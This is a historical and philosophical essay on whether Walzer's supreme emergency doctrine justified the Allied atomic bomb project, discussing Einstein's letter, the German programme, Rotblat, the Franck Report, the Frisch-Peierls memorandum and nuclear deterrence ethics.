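American officials also hoped the bomb would help win the war. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that using atomic bombs successfully "might be determining in the war effort". He added that it would be exceedingly serious if the enemy got there first. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, quotes the memo as evidence of how strongly the fear of Germany drove the project, but Bush put the hope of winning the war first. That hope does not amount to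 an emergency, so if the Allied project met Walzer's test, it did so because of the threat of a German bomb.

### The letter to Roosevelt

*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* (Einstein, 1939) is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Einstein thought it almost certain that physicists could soon set up a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, but he called the bombs that might follow "much less certain". He thought one carried into a port by boat might destroy the port and some of the surrounding territory, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He wrote that the situation called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action", but the action he proposed was modest. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, attend to the supply of uranium ore, and find money for experiments that were straining university budgets.

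Einstein mentioned Germany's conduct only at the end of his letter. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested that this might be because the son of a German under-secretary of state worked at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, where scientists were repeating some of the American work. This was weak evidence of a bomb programme but better evidence that somebody in Berlin had noticed what uranium might do, which was enough to support a request for research.

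Einstein came to regret the letter. He told *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing", according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1952 he wrote in a Japanese magazine that he had been well aware of the danger to mankind but "did not see any other way out", as National Geographic (2017) reports. The chemist Linus Pauling visited him in 1954 and noted in his diary that Einstein called signing the letter his "one great mistake". The Israeli site Madan, which quotes the diary, adds that Einstein gave the danger of the Germans making the bomb as an excuse.

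The *Newsweek* remark rests on a fact Einstein learned only afterwards, and he did not say that he had misread the evidence in 1939. Walzer judges Churchill by what Churchill could see at the time, and by that standard Einstein had little to blame himself for. The remark to Pauling is harsher, but even there Einstein did not say that he should have known better.

Other émigré physicists were more frightened than the letter suggests. Scientists in Berlin had been the first to split uranium, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was still working in Germany. Many physicists thought the Germans might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

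A German bomb would have posed the kind of danger the test requires, though perhaps not for the reason people gave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the bomb in Liverpool and at Los Alamos, thought Hitler could win the war with it. Popp and colleagues think a few bombs could at most have saved Germany from defeat, and that Germany would have needed several by the end of 1944 at the latest to change the course of the war. But if Germany had used them to force a truce, it would have kept much of Europe, where it was exterminating the Jews. That would satisfy even Primoratz's stricter standard, under which only the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land counts.

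### What Germany actually had

Germany had a wartime uranium research effort but no full-scale programme to build a bomb. The historian Mark Walker writes that a few dozen scientists studied isotope separation and experimented with model reactors. From late 1941 the army ordnance office that had set up the research concluded that it could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a group of officers that he was sceptical about a bomb. Germany abandoned the idea after that meeting, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*.

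Speer kept funding research, but on a small scale. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate that the entire German nuclear effort cost 10 million marks during the war, half of one per cent of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket. By the end of the war, the Germans had neither separated the uranium isotopes nor got a reactor running.

Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) calls their research a nuclear weapons programme and argues that the team knew what it was doing. Popp and colleagues reply that the Germans, unlike Frisch and Peierls in 1940, never understood how a bomb would work, and that Germany never started a bomb programme, so there was none to fail. Both sides rely on conversations that British officers secretly recorded in 1945 at Farm Hall, the English house where the Allies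 held ten German scientists. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* records Heisenberg saying there that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. The dispute matters much more for the scientists' reputations than for the Allies' case, because neither side thinks the German state made the industrial effort that a bomb required.

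The fear was not foolish, however. Walker judges that the American and German projects were comparable until the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was always beyond Germany's means, but that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. Even with that early start, they give Germany only a minor chance of success. Heisenberg also made a race argument, persuading German leaders that the research had to continue because the Americans were probably doing the same.

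The danger of a German bomb therefore faded in the same summer as the danger of conquest, just before the Americans began to build on a large scale. From then on, the Allied project was a response to a German bomb that its leaders still feared because they did not know the danger was gone.

### The timing problem

If imminence simply means closeness in time, a test of imminence would never permit work on a weapon that takes years to make. The work would have to begin while the danger was still too distant to pass the test, because a weapon begun when the danger was only months away would be finished too late to help.

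The natural fix is to measure imminence against the time the remedy takes. Suppose the enemy will have its bomb on date *D*, and one's own bomb takes time *T* to build. The last safe day to start is then *D* − *T*. On this measure, the danger counts as imminent once that day arrives, even if *D* is still years away.

If a German bomb was due in the middle of 1944 and an Allied one would take three years to build, the last safe day to start was in the middle of 1941. If the Germans had really been two years ahead of the first American test, which took place in July 1945, their bomb would have been ready in July 1943. The Allies would then have had to start by July 1940, and Groves's appointment would have come more than two years too late.

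In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the American bomb project, expected a weapon between the autumn of 1944 and the start of 1945. It also warned that if the war dragged on, the Germans might be first, and the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could reply. An American bomb finished after a German one would have come too late to prevent a German monopoly, though it could have ended it.

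| Date | What happened | Was a German bomb imminent, given the time an Allied one would take? |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 1939 | Einstein's letter; the German army begins uranium research | Nobody could tell, because nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. Finding out was urgent. |
| March to summer 1940 | Frisch and Peierls explain how a bomb could work; Germany's last chance to start in time for 1944 | Yes, if Germany was two years ahead |
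| Middle of 1941 | Last safe day for the Allies to start, if a German bomb was due in mid-1944 | Yes, on that assumption |
| June to September 1942 | Heisenberg meets Speer; Groves takes command | No in fact, but the Allies did not know it |
| August 1943 | American planners fear that Germany may be first | No in fact, though they still had some reason for fear |
| November 1944 | American investigators read German papers in Strasbourg | No, and the Allies now had good evidence of it |
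| May to August 1945 | Germany surrenders; the Americans test the bomb and use it on Japan | No |

The adjusted condition is looser than Walzer's, perhaps too loose. A state whose weapon takes thirty years to build could justify building it by citing a danger thirty years away. Uncertainty about the enemy adds to the problem. Nobody in Washington knew *D*, and a planner who uses the earliest date he cannot rule out will nearly always find that the last safe day is today or has already passed. Groves reasoned this way. He later recalled that without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry, and that any other assumption would have been "unsound and dangerous". By that rule, a rival with good physicists is enough to create an emergency, which lasts longer when less is known about the rival.

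The condition still excludes building the bomb as an answer to the danger of conquest in 1940, because the last safe day to start had passed before anyone knew how to make one. It permitted experiments in 1939, but not vast factories. It also did not justify carrying on once *D* had moved beyond the end of the war.

The test would exclude more if it came with a duty to keep checking. Churchill had little time for inquiries when he considered bombing cities in 1940, but the people making the atomic bomb had years. Walzer requires a leader to study the case as closely as possible and to look for alternatives, and one study at the outset cannot be enough when the weapon takes years to build. If a weapon takes longer to build, its makers have more chances to find out whether they need it, and less excuse for not checking.

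### Silence, sabotage, spying and ordinary victory

The least demanding alternative was for physicists to keep quiet. Szilard had worked out in 1933 that neutrons might drive a chain reaction, and had kept the idea secret. When news of fission broke in January 1939, he meant to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to do the same, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back. Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April, and by the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project, as Ord recounts. After that, physicists could not keep the basic idea from Germany by staying silent.

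Withholding technical details may have done more. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his work on graphite, a material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, given up on it, and never discovered their mistake. Their reactor work then depended on heavy water, which also slows neutrons but is scarcer, and the world's main source of it was a plant in Norway.

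The Allies attacked that plant repeatedly. Ord says it is unclear whether enough heavy water ever reached Germany for a plutonium programme, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* cites a newspaper's judgement that the best-known commando raid slowed the Germans but did not stop them. Sabotage alone was therefore a gamble. A graphite reactor would have needed no heavy water, and the Allies could not count on the Germans having made an error about graphite.

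They could also have bombed whatever factories Germany built. At Farm Hall the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that even if Germany had put as much effort into a bomb as the Americans had, American aircraft would have destroyed the plants. A German equivalent of Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Americans enriched uranium, would have been very hard to hide. Oak Ridge had one of the largest buildings in the world and eventually used nearly 1% of the electricity generated in the United States, which generated about three times as much electricity as Germany. A raid on such a plant would have been an attack on a military object, so it would not have needed the emergency exemption. The argument is harder to make for plutonium, because the American plutonium works cost only about half as much as the V-2 programme.

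All these methods depended on intelligence, and the Allies gathered surprisingly little of it. Ord finds it puzzling that governments so afraid of a German bomb hardly spied on the German programme before the Normandy landings. The intelligence they had was fragmentary and, as Preston (2017) emphasises, hard to interpret, but some of it was informative. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) describes how a senior Norwegian at the heavy-water plant told the British that by the summer of 1942 its shipments were going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. This suggested experiments more than industrial production. According to this popular account, the British did not pass the news to the Americans. The information could not rule out a third site, but it was a good reason to look harder before committing a vast sum, as the Americans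 were about to do.

Conventional victory finally removed the danger. In February 1943 a German army surrendered at Stalingrad, and by the end of that year Germany was plainly losing. But the Allies could count on this alternative to the bomb only if Germany did not get an atomic weapon first, and in 1942 they had no good way to rule that out. Given what they knew, starting the full project was defensible under the adjusted condition, though their failure to investigate makes it less defensible than it appears in Walzer's picture of anxious refugees. By early 1944 the case for continuing was much weaker, and a foreign physicist saw why soon after arriving at Los Alamos.

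### Rotblat and the papers from Strasbourg

Rotblat, a Pole, thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 but tried to put it out of his mind because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he describes struggling with the question all that summer. Germany's conquest of Poland convinced him to work on the bomb, so that Britain could deter Hitler from using one by threatening to retaliate.

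Rotblat reached Los Alamos at the beginning of 1944 and soon concluded that his fear of a German bomb had been groundless. The Americans had intact industry and everything they wanted, yet they were still far from a bomb. Germany, under bombardment, could hardly be doing better. He stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. This worry was reasonable, since plutonium was a shortcut of a sort, and Allied intelligence also thought it Germany's best prospect. But every leader of the project could have compared the American and German efforts as Rotblat did, with far better figures than he had.

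In March 1944 Rotblat heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, he admits that he may not have the exact words but is certain of the meaning. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt this was a betrayal of an ally. His memory of a dinner forty years earlier is not strong evidence of American policy, but it does explain why he had begun to doubt that he was working for the purpose that had brought him to the project.

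The best evidence about Germany came from the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies through Europe. Its scientific head was the physicist Samuel Goudsmit. When the Allies took Strasbourg in November 1944, the German scientists in custody refused to talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers at the university, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that the Germans did not have an atomic bomb and were unlikely to make one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Americans had believed that the Germans were well ahead of them, Houghton writes in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence. The mission later seized the German laboratories and some 400 secret reports, and found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development.

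Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. The head of security produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets, which Rotblat easily refuted. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife in Poland.

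Few other scientists left the project as Rotblat did. Galison and Bernstein (1989) write in *In Any Light* that virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat. Rotblat thought the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some of his colleagues hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he says, had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The physicist Richard Feynman said near the end of his life that he had forgotten, in the rush to finish, to think about why he had joined, as Byers (2002) recalls in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*.

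Walzer excuses the scientists partly because, he says, they had largely finished their work by the time the truth about Germany came out, leaving technicians and politicians in charge. The dates do not fit this well. In November 1944 only one of the three plutonium reactors had started up, and it had run into trouble. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge received its first gas in January 1945. In April Groves told Stimson that "scientific difficulties" had ended his hope of having the plutonium bomb by late spring. The project still needed its physicists for at least half a year after Strasbourg. If many had left with Rotblat, they might have delayed it, though nobody can say by how much.

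Secrecy also affected what the scientists could reasonably believe. If an emergency depends on reasonable belief, it can end on different days for different people, and may last longest for those whose superiors tell them least. Makhijani writes that Groves used the fear of a German bomb to drive his staff on. Security officers prevented Rotblat from explaining his departure, so his colleagues did not hear the best argument for leaving too.

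Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation. He did not conclude that he had been wrong to begin work on the bomb. His conduct fits Walzer's test more closely than any government's does, because he overcame his scruples when the danger seemed real and stopped when he learned that it was not.

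### Japan as the target

Groves told Stimson in the same April 1945 memo that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". If so, the government had been making the weapon for use against Japan while its scientists believed they were making it because of Germany. In 1995 Makhijani put the evidence to several of them. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed. He had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered it the same way.

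The earliest evidence is the Military Policy Committee's meeting of May 1943, where members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk as a target. According to Groves's summary, they chose the Japanese because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, which the Americans did not intend to use in Europe. British Lancasters could have carried it against Germany. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might perhaps use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration", and their note did not mention using it on Germany.

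Makhijani concedes that this evidence is fragmentary and that the 1943 discussion was speculative. The evidence also does not prove that the German threat was a pretext. The committee avoided Germany because its members believed the Germans had a bomb project and might learn from a bomb that failed to explode, so their choice of target assumed a race with Germany. A government that feared a German bomb could, without contradiction, plan to keep its own in reserve against Hitler and use it first elsewhere.

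The evidence does undermine the idea that the project's purpose changed only after Germany was beaten. From 1943 the project had two purposes, and no supreme emergency supported using the bomb on Japan. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a weapon for a first strike. He thinks this explains why Szilard seems to have changed his mind about the bomb, when really the project's goals had changed.

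By 1945 officials were giving reasons for going ahead with the bomb that had nothing to do with Germany. On 3 March Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Later that month the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard of no one who was, and that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorised the work. According to Groves's record, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead".

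They did not say what the necessity was. In Walzer's terms there was none, because the risk of embarrassment over spending two billion dollars is not a supreme emergency. The war with Japan was a weightier reason, and many of the scientists who stayed sincerely accepted it. But the argument was that the bomb would end the war sooner and with fewer losses, and Walzer rejects arguments of that kind.

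### The Franck Report

The most organised protest came from the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, where the main work was finished and people had time to think. A committee of seven under James Franck, a German-born physicist, sent a report to Stimson on 11 June 1945. The committee, which included Szilard and Seaborg, called the bomb a "means of indiscriminate destruction" and advised against an early attack on Japan without warning. It wanted the United States to reveal the weapon by exploding it in an uninhabited place.

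The Franck committee argued mainly on political grounds that if the United States used the bomb first, it would lose support around the world, start an arms race and make it harder to reach an agreement on controlling such weapons. It treated the bomb as a problem of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency". The committee accepted that the weapon would exist and tried to influence what the government did with it. It did not ask the laboratories to stop, or argue that the end of the German danger had removed the justification for making the bomb, a conclusion Rotblat had reached six months earlier.

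The protest came after the Interim Committee had agreed, on 1 June, to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. The physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note that Byers thinks he meant to blunt its effect. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific advisory panel, on which Compton sat with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, answered that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

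The panel was comparing ways of defeating a country that had already lost the war at sea, not ways of averting a disaster. Szilard kept trying to get scientists to oppose the bombing publicly on moral grounds. By 1960 he no longer thought a demonstration had been the real issue. He said the United States could have negotiated, and that forcing a sudden end to the war by threatening violence would have been just as immoral as using violence.

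## Whether an emergency that excuses use also excuses building

Walzer wrote about the emergency exemption with Bomber Command in mind. Bomber Command already had its aircraft, so Churchill only had to decide where to send them. The physicists of 1940 had no bomb, so a permission to attack civilians in an emergency would have been of no use to them unless it also covered the several years of work needed to build one.

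Whether an emergency that excuses using a weapon also excuses building it depends partly on why the weapon is built. A government might build an atomic bomb to attack an enemy or to deter an attack. Either way, its scientists give other people a new means of killing, and the philosopher John Forge, of Sydney University, thinks this is wrong however good their reasons are.

### Building a bomb to use it

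If leaders may destroy a city in an emergency, and somebody must build the bomb first, it seems that somebody may build it. But the permission to build depends entirely on the permission to use. Bellamy denies that a supreme emergency can ever override noncombatant immunity, so he would have to say that nobody may build a bomb to destroy a city, however close the enemy is.

Bellamy reports that the philosopher Brian Orend calls this position "let justice be done though the heavens fall" and finds it unrealistic. Orend thinks that in a supreme emergency every option open to a leader involves a severe moral violation. His view may permit the bomb, but if destroying a city is still wrong when a leader has to do it, the people who make the bomb are preparing a wrong that the emergency will not make innocent.

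The permission to build also depends on how good the builders' forecast is. A commander deciding whether to bomb a city can look at the war as it stands that day, but the builders decide years earlier, and someone else will choose the target. Suppose, with invented figures, that they see a 30% chance of finishing the bomb during the emergency and a 50% chance of finishing it afterward, under leaders who will use it anyway to shorten the war. Walzer's exemption would cover the first outcome but not the second, which is more likely. The builders therefore need good reason to think that the bomb will be ready in time and that leaders will not use it if the emergency has passed. The American project outlived the German threat, and American leaders used the bomb on Japan.

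### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

Frisch and Peierls gave a different reason for building. Early in 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen to a large lump of pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits most readily. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but had not put numbers into it. They now did so and got about 600 grams, which made a bomb look well within reach. Reed puts the modern value at about 46 kilograms and explains that they had overestimated how easily neutrons split the nuclei.

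Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, told the British government that a bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They had no information that Germany was working on one, but thought it might be, because all the theoretical data were in print. Since no shelter could protect people on a large scale, they concluded that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb." Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had a bomb. They urged the government to start production at once, even if it did not intend to attack with the weapon.

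They warned, however, that civilian deaths from drifting radioactive material "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country." They considered setting off a bomb as a depth charge near a naval base, a military target, but expected flooding and radiation to kill a great many civilians even there.

Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain could decently use the bomb, but they still wanted Britain to make it. They did not explain how a country could threaten to use a weapon that it might be wrong to use, or what it should do if Germany attacked anyway. The omission is understandable in a three-page note by two physicists, but philosophers have argued about these questions ever since.

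The case for urgency relied heavily on Frisch and Peierls's mistaken estimate of the critical mass. They thought a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention, so Britain could not count on finding and bombing it. In their memorandum, they estimated that about 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, Germany would need six days to make 600 grams, their estimate of the critical mass, but 460 days to make 46 kilograms, the correct figure. With the correct figure, a German bomb would have looked slower to make and the plant harder to hide. Frisch and Peierls identified the critical size as the main uncertainty and proposed settling it as soon as somebody had separated a small amount of uranium.

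A counter-threat is also a strange defence, because it cannot physically stop a bomb and works only if the enemy's leader cares enough about what would happen to his own country. Rotblat joined the British project for the reason Frisch and Peierls gave, but he later decided that the threat would not have worked on Hitler. He thought Hitler's last order from his Berlin bunker would probably have been to destroy London, whatever the consequences for Germany.

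### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), distinguishes two groups among those who reject full-scale nuclear war but would keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Some think a few limited uses would be legitimate. Others, who have more to explain, think every use would be wrong but still want the weapons. Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), asks what follows for what states do now, including manufacturing the weapons, if using them would be wrong.

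The American Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey answered that "whatever is wrong to do is wrong to threaten," a line Walzer quotes in the chapter on deterrence in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Ramsey applies this only when the person making the threat means it. A police officer who would never carry out his threat to shoot a kidnapper's daughter may be doing something ugly, but he does not intend to kill a child.

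Ramsey's answer rests on what philosophers call the wrongful intentions principle. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a University of Wisconsin dissertation, defines it as the claim that nobody may plan to do, in some future situation, what it would be wrong to do in that situation. If it would be wrong to burn Hamburg after Germany had burned London, it is wrong to intend to burn Hamburg in that event. A sincere deterrent threat includes that intention, so the threat is wrong too, and so is building a bomb in order to make the threat. The argument assumes that retaliating against a city would be wrong.

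Ramsey illustrates the point with a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because the authorities have tied a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer thinks the analogy is misleading because the babies are captives, probably traumatised for life, while the millions of people whom a nuclear threat puts at risk live normally and hardly notice it. He instead imagines a state that deters murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Even if the policy worked so well that the police never killed anybody, we would not admire the officials who designed it or the officers who stood ready to carry it out. He concludes that nuclear deterrence is likewise immoral because it involves a commitment to murder, not because of what it does to the people it threatens.

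Walzer comes closest to discussing the people who build weapons in a footnote about a computer that would launch missiles automatically after an enemy attack. He argues that the people who designed the program, and the leaders who ordered it, would be responsible for the retaliation even though nobody would decide to launch at the time, because they had planned it and intended it to happen under certain conditions. A physicist who builds an ordinary bomb for retaliation is less involved, since a cabinet still has to decide whether to use it. But he cannot say that retaliation has nothing to do with him if it is the whole reason for his work.

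### Kavka's paradox

The philosopher Gregory Kavka attacked the wrongful intentions principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagines a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The nation knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race. Retaliation would also punish the leaders who attacked and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but these benefits would be nowhere near enough to justify it.

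Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one when he reasonably and correctly believes four things. First, preventing an extremely harmful and unjust offence probably requires him to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people. Second, this intention would very likely deter the offence. Third, the harm he threatens is very great, but not much greater than the harm he hopes to prevent. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

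Kavka argues that in such a case it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention has effects of its own. If it succeeds, N never acts on it and nobody dies on either side. In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka writes that such "evil" intentions "may pave the road to heaven" because they prevent terrible offences without harming anyone.

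Another difficulty is that N's leaders may be unable to form the intention. People who are sure they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, just as someone cannot intend to drink poison that he knows he will refuse. To deter the attack, the leaders would have to turn themselves into people who would retaliate. Kavka accepts the odd result that a good person might have a duty to make himself worse.

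David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), agrees that it can be right to form such an intention and wrong to fulfil it. Kenny tries to avoid the paradox by denying that forming the intention can be right, and David Gauthier by holding that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Gauthier's solution is hard to accept, because by the time N retaliates, the threat has failed and retaliation can only add to the dead. Lewis also points out that forming the intention might be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work.

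Those other reasons matter a great deal for the bomb of the 1940s. Kavka requires the agent's beliefs to be correct as well as reasonable. Britain and the United States reasonably feared a German bomb, but there was none, so they were never in a Special Deterrent Situation. At most, they could be excused for reasonably believing they were in one. They also could not be confident that a threat would very likely deter Hitler. Kavka's argument does refute the wrongful intentions principle as a rule without exceptions. If an intention were almost certain to save millions of people and never lead to any killing, refusing to form it would put a clean conscience ahead of those people's lives. But the argument gets weaker as the chance of failure rises, and Frisch and Peierls did not estimate that chance.

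Rejecting the principle does not justify deterrence either. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan describes the argument from wrongful intention as probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects that argument but thinks other moral arguments against deterrence are strong.

### Bluffing, and building in secret

A government could try to avoid the wrongful intention by bluffing. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the lawyer John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez argue that nuclear deterrence cannot be a bluff or consist purely of threats against military forces. They do not accept deterrence as a lesser evil or as a step towards disarmament, and they conclude that it cannot be justified.

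The strongest argument against bluffing concerns the people who would carry out the threat. A prime minister might privately resolve never to fire, but the crews and officers under him do not know that. Walzer describes thousands of men, trained in mass destruction and drilled in instant obedience, who stand ready to act. A leader who bluffs has to get all of them to intend to fire when he does not, and if he dies or loses office, his successor inherits the weapons without his private resolve.

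If the threat is sincere, it includes a conditional intention to kill the innocent, which these three authors hold to be wrong whatever it prevents. Grisez had already concluded in a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, that everyone who shares the intention should repent and help to dismantle the deterrent immediately, and that nothing the Soviet Union might do in response could justify keeping it. In 1988 Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* treated the book as a conservative defence of unilateral disarmament. By the same reasoning, the Allies should not have prepared a nuclear threat in 1942, even if Hitler was about to have a bomb and they had no other answer to it.

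Ramsey wanted to avoid this conclusion without giving up his principle. He proposed that a state threaten only military targets and let the enemy be deterred by the enormous number of civilians who would die as a side effect. If that was not enough, the state could rely on merely possessing the weapons, since an enemy could never be certain that it would spare his cities. As a last resort, it could make itself appear ready to destroy cities without intending to do so.

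Walzer replies that deaths are hardly a side effect if the whole strategy depends on them. He grants that owning a rifle is innocent enough, because people make and keep rifles for many purposes. But a state keeps an atomic bomb for the threat it poses, and people are responsible for the threats they live by, even silent ones. He doubts there is much moral difference between Ramsey's versions of deterrence and would rather admit that all of them rest on immoral threats.

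The Allied project does not fit this debate very well because it was secret, and a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Frisch and Peierls asked for secrecy because a rumour might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. Under their plan, Britain would have built the bomb in secret and revealed it only if Germany turned out to have one. While building it, Britain would not have been threatening anyone. At most, it would have intended to make a threat if Germany had a bomb, and to carry it out under a further condition.

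Someone could therefore help to build a bomb while leaving open whether Britain should ever threaten to use it. Building is easier to defend than deterrence because the government can still decide to make no threat, and can dismantle the bomb if no German one appears. This defence works only if the government has not already decided, so it would not have helped a scientist who knew that his leaders had settled on using the bomb.

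### "A permanent condition"

Walzer agrees with Ramsey that a sincere threat to destroy cities is immoral, but he does not ask states to give it up. In an ordinary war, a side that keeps the rules can usually make up for any disadvantage in some other way, but a country without nuclear weapons has no defence against an enemy willing to use them. Both sides would do better to disarm together, but neither can bring that about alone, so each will choose to threaten the other. Walzer writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition" and that deterrence is a bad way of coping with it, though perhaps the only practical one.

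This is a considerable change from Walzer's account of 1940. He justified bombing German cities by the unique horror of Nazism, but for deterrence he thinks it is enough that a nation would lose the values central to its independence if it surrendered. He says that the case does not depend on thinking Stalinism a great evil, and the adversary's character makes little difference. This standard is close to the weakest of the four that Primoratz found in Walzer's writings, although Walzer also has in mind the danger that a nuclear war would destroy both sides completely.

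Walzer has also loosened the condition of imminence. A nuclear attack could come on any day, but on most days nobody expects one. People who live on an earthquake fault are in the same position, and we would not say that they are in a permanent emergency that excuses breaking into shops. Walzer could call most of the bombing of Germany unjustified because it came after Britain's emergency had ended. If the nuclear emergency never ends, he cannot say when a government has relied on it as an excuse for too long.

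Walzer might answer that a threat needs less justification than a massacre. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," he writes, and as long as the threat works it kills nobody. But deterrence carries some risk of failing every year, and the risk accumulates. If it were 1% a year, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 2% over two years and about 39% over fifty. A government could reasonably accept a risk for the length of one war that it should not accept indefinitely.

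Walzer partly recognises this. He insists that "supreme emergency is never a stable position", and that states have an obligation to look for ways out and even to take risks to find them. A government that pleads a permanent emergency while making no effort to end it therefore loses its excuse. This does limit governments, but only weakly, because Walzer declines to describe the alternatives and sets no date by which a government must have found one. Its leaders can always say that the time is not yet right.

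The first state to build a bomb faces a particular problem. Walzer observes that each new balance of terror is morally just like the original one, so if one state may build a bomb because its enemy has one, so may the next. By 1945 the Soviet Union had a better claim of this kind than Britain had in 1940, because the American bomb existed and the German one did not. The Allies set out to counter a nuclear threat and instead created the first one. They can plead that they did not know, but they cannot justify starting the project by a permanent condition that the project itself created.

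A permanent emergency is better described as a standing danger. Deterrence may be a defensible response to it, for reasons like Kavka's, but the exemption Walzer derived from the summer of 1940 does not cover it. The case Frisch and Peierls made was much closer to the emergency of 1940. They were worried about a particular enemy, they gave a reason to hurry, and evidence could show that the danger was over.

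### Forge's case against designing weapons

Forge became interested in weapons research because of the atomic bomb. His argument does not depend on any ban on intentional killing, and it applies to rifles as much as to bombs. He sets out most of it in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) and in an exchange with the military ethicist Jai Galliott, published as Galliott and Forge (2021), *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It runs roughly as follows:

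1. It is wrong to harm people without justification, and the only justification is that doing so prevents at least as much harm.
2. It is also wrong knowingly to provide the means to harm, unless the harm is justified. Forge calls this the means principle.
3. The primary purpose of a weapon is to kill or injure, so anyone who designs one knowingly provides the means to harm.
4. A design outlasts the occasion for which somebody made it, and other people can build from it again and again.
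5. The designer cannot know or control what those people will do.
6. No weapon is inherently defensive, so the designer cannot solve the problem by choosing the right kind.
7. A designer therefore never has good enough reason to believe that her work will do only justified harm, and should not do it.

The fourth premise separates designing from manufacturing. Forge thinks Soviet factories were entirely justified in building T-34 tanks to fight Germany. But the Soviet Union also used T-34s to put down the East German uprising in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956. Even if none of the tanks built in 1943 had survived, it could have built more from the same design. Designs can last much longer than that, and enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BCE.

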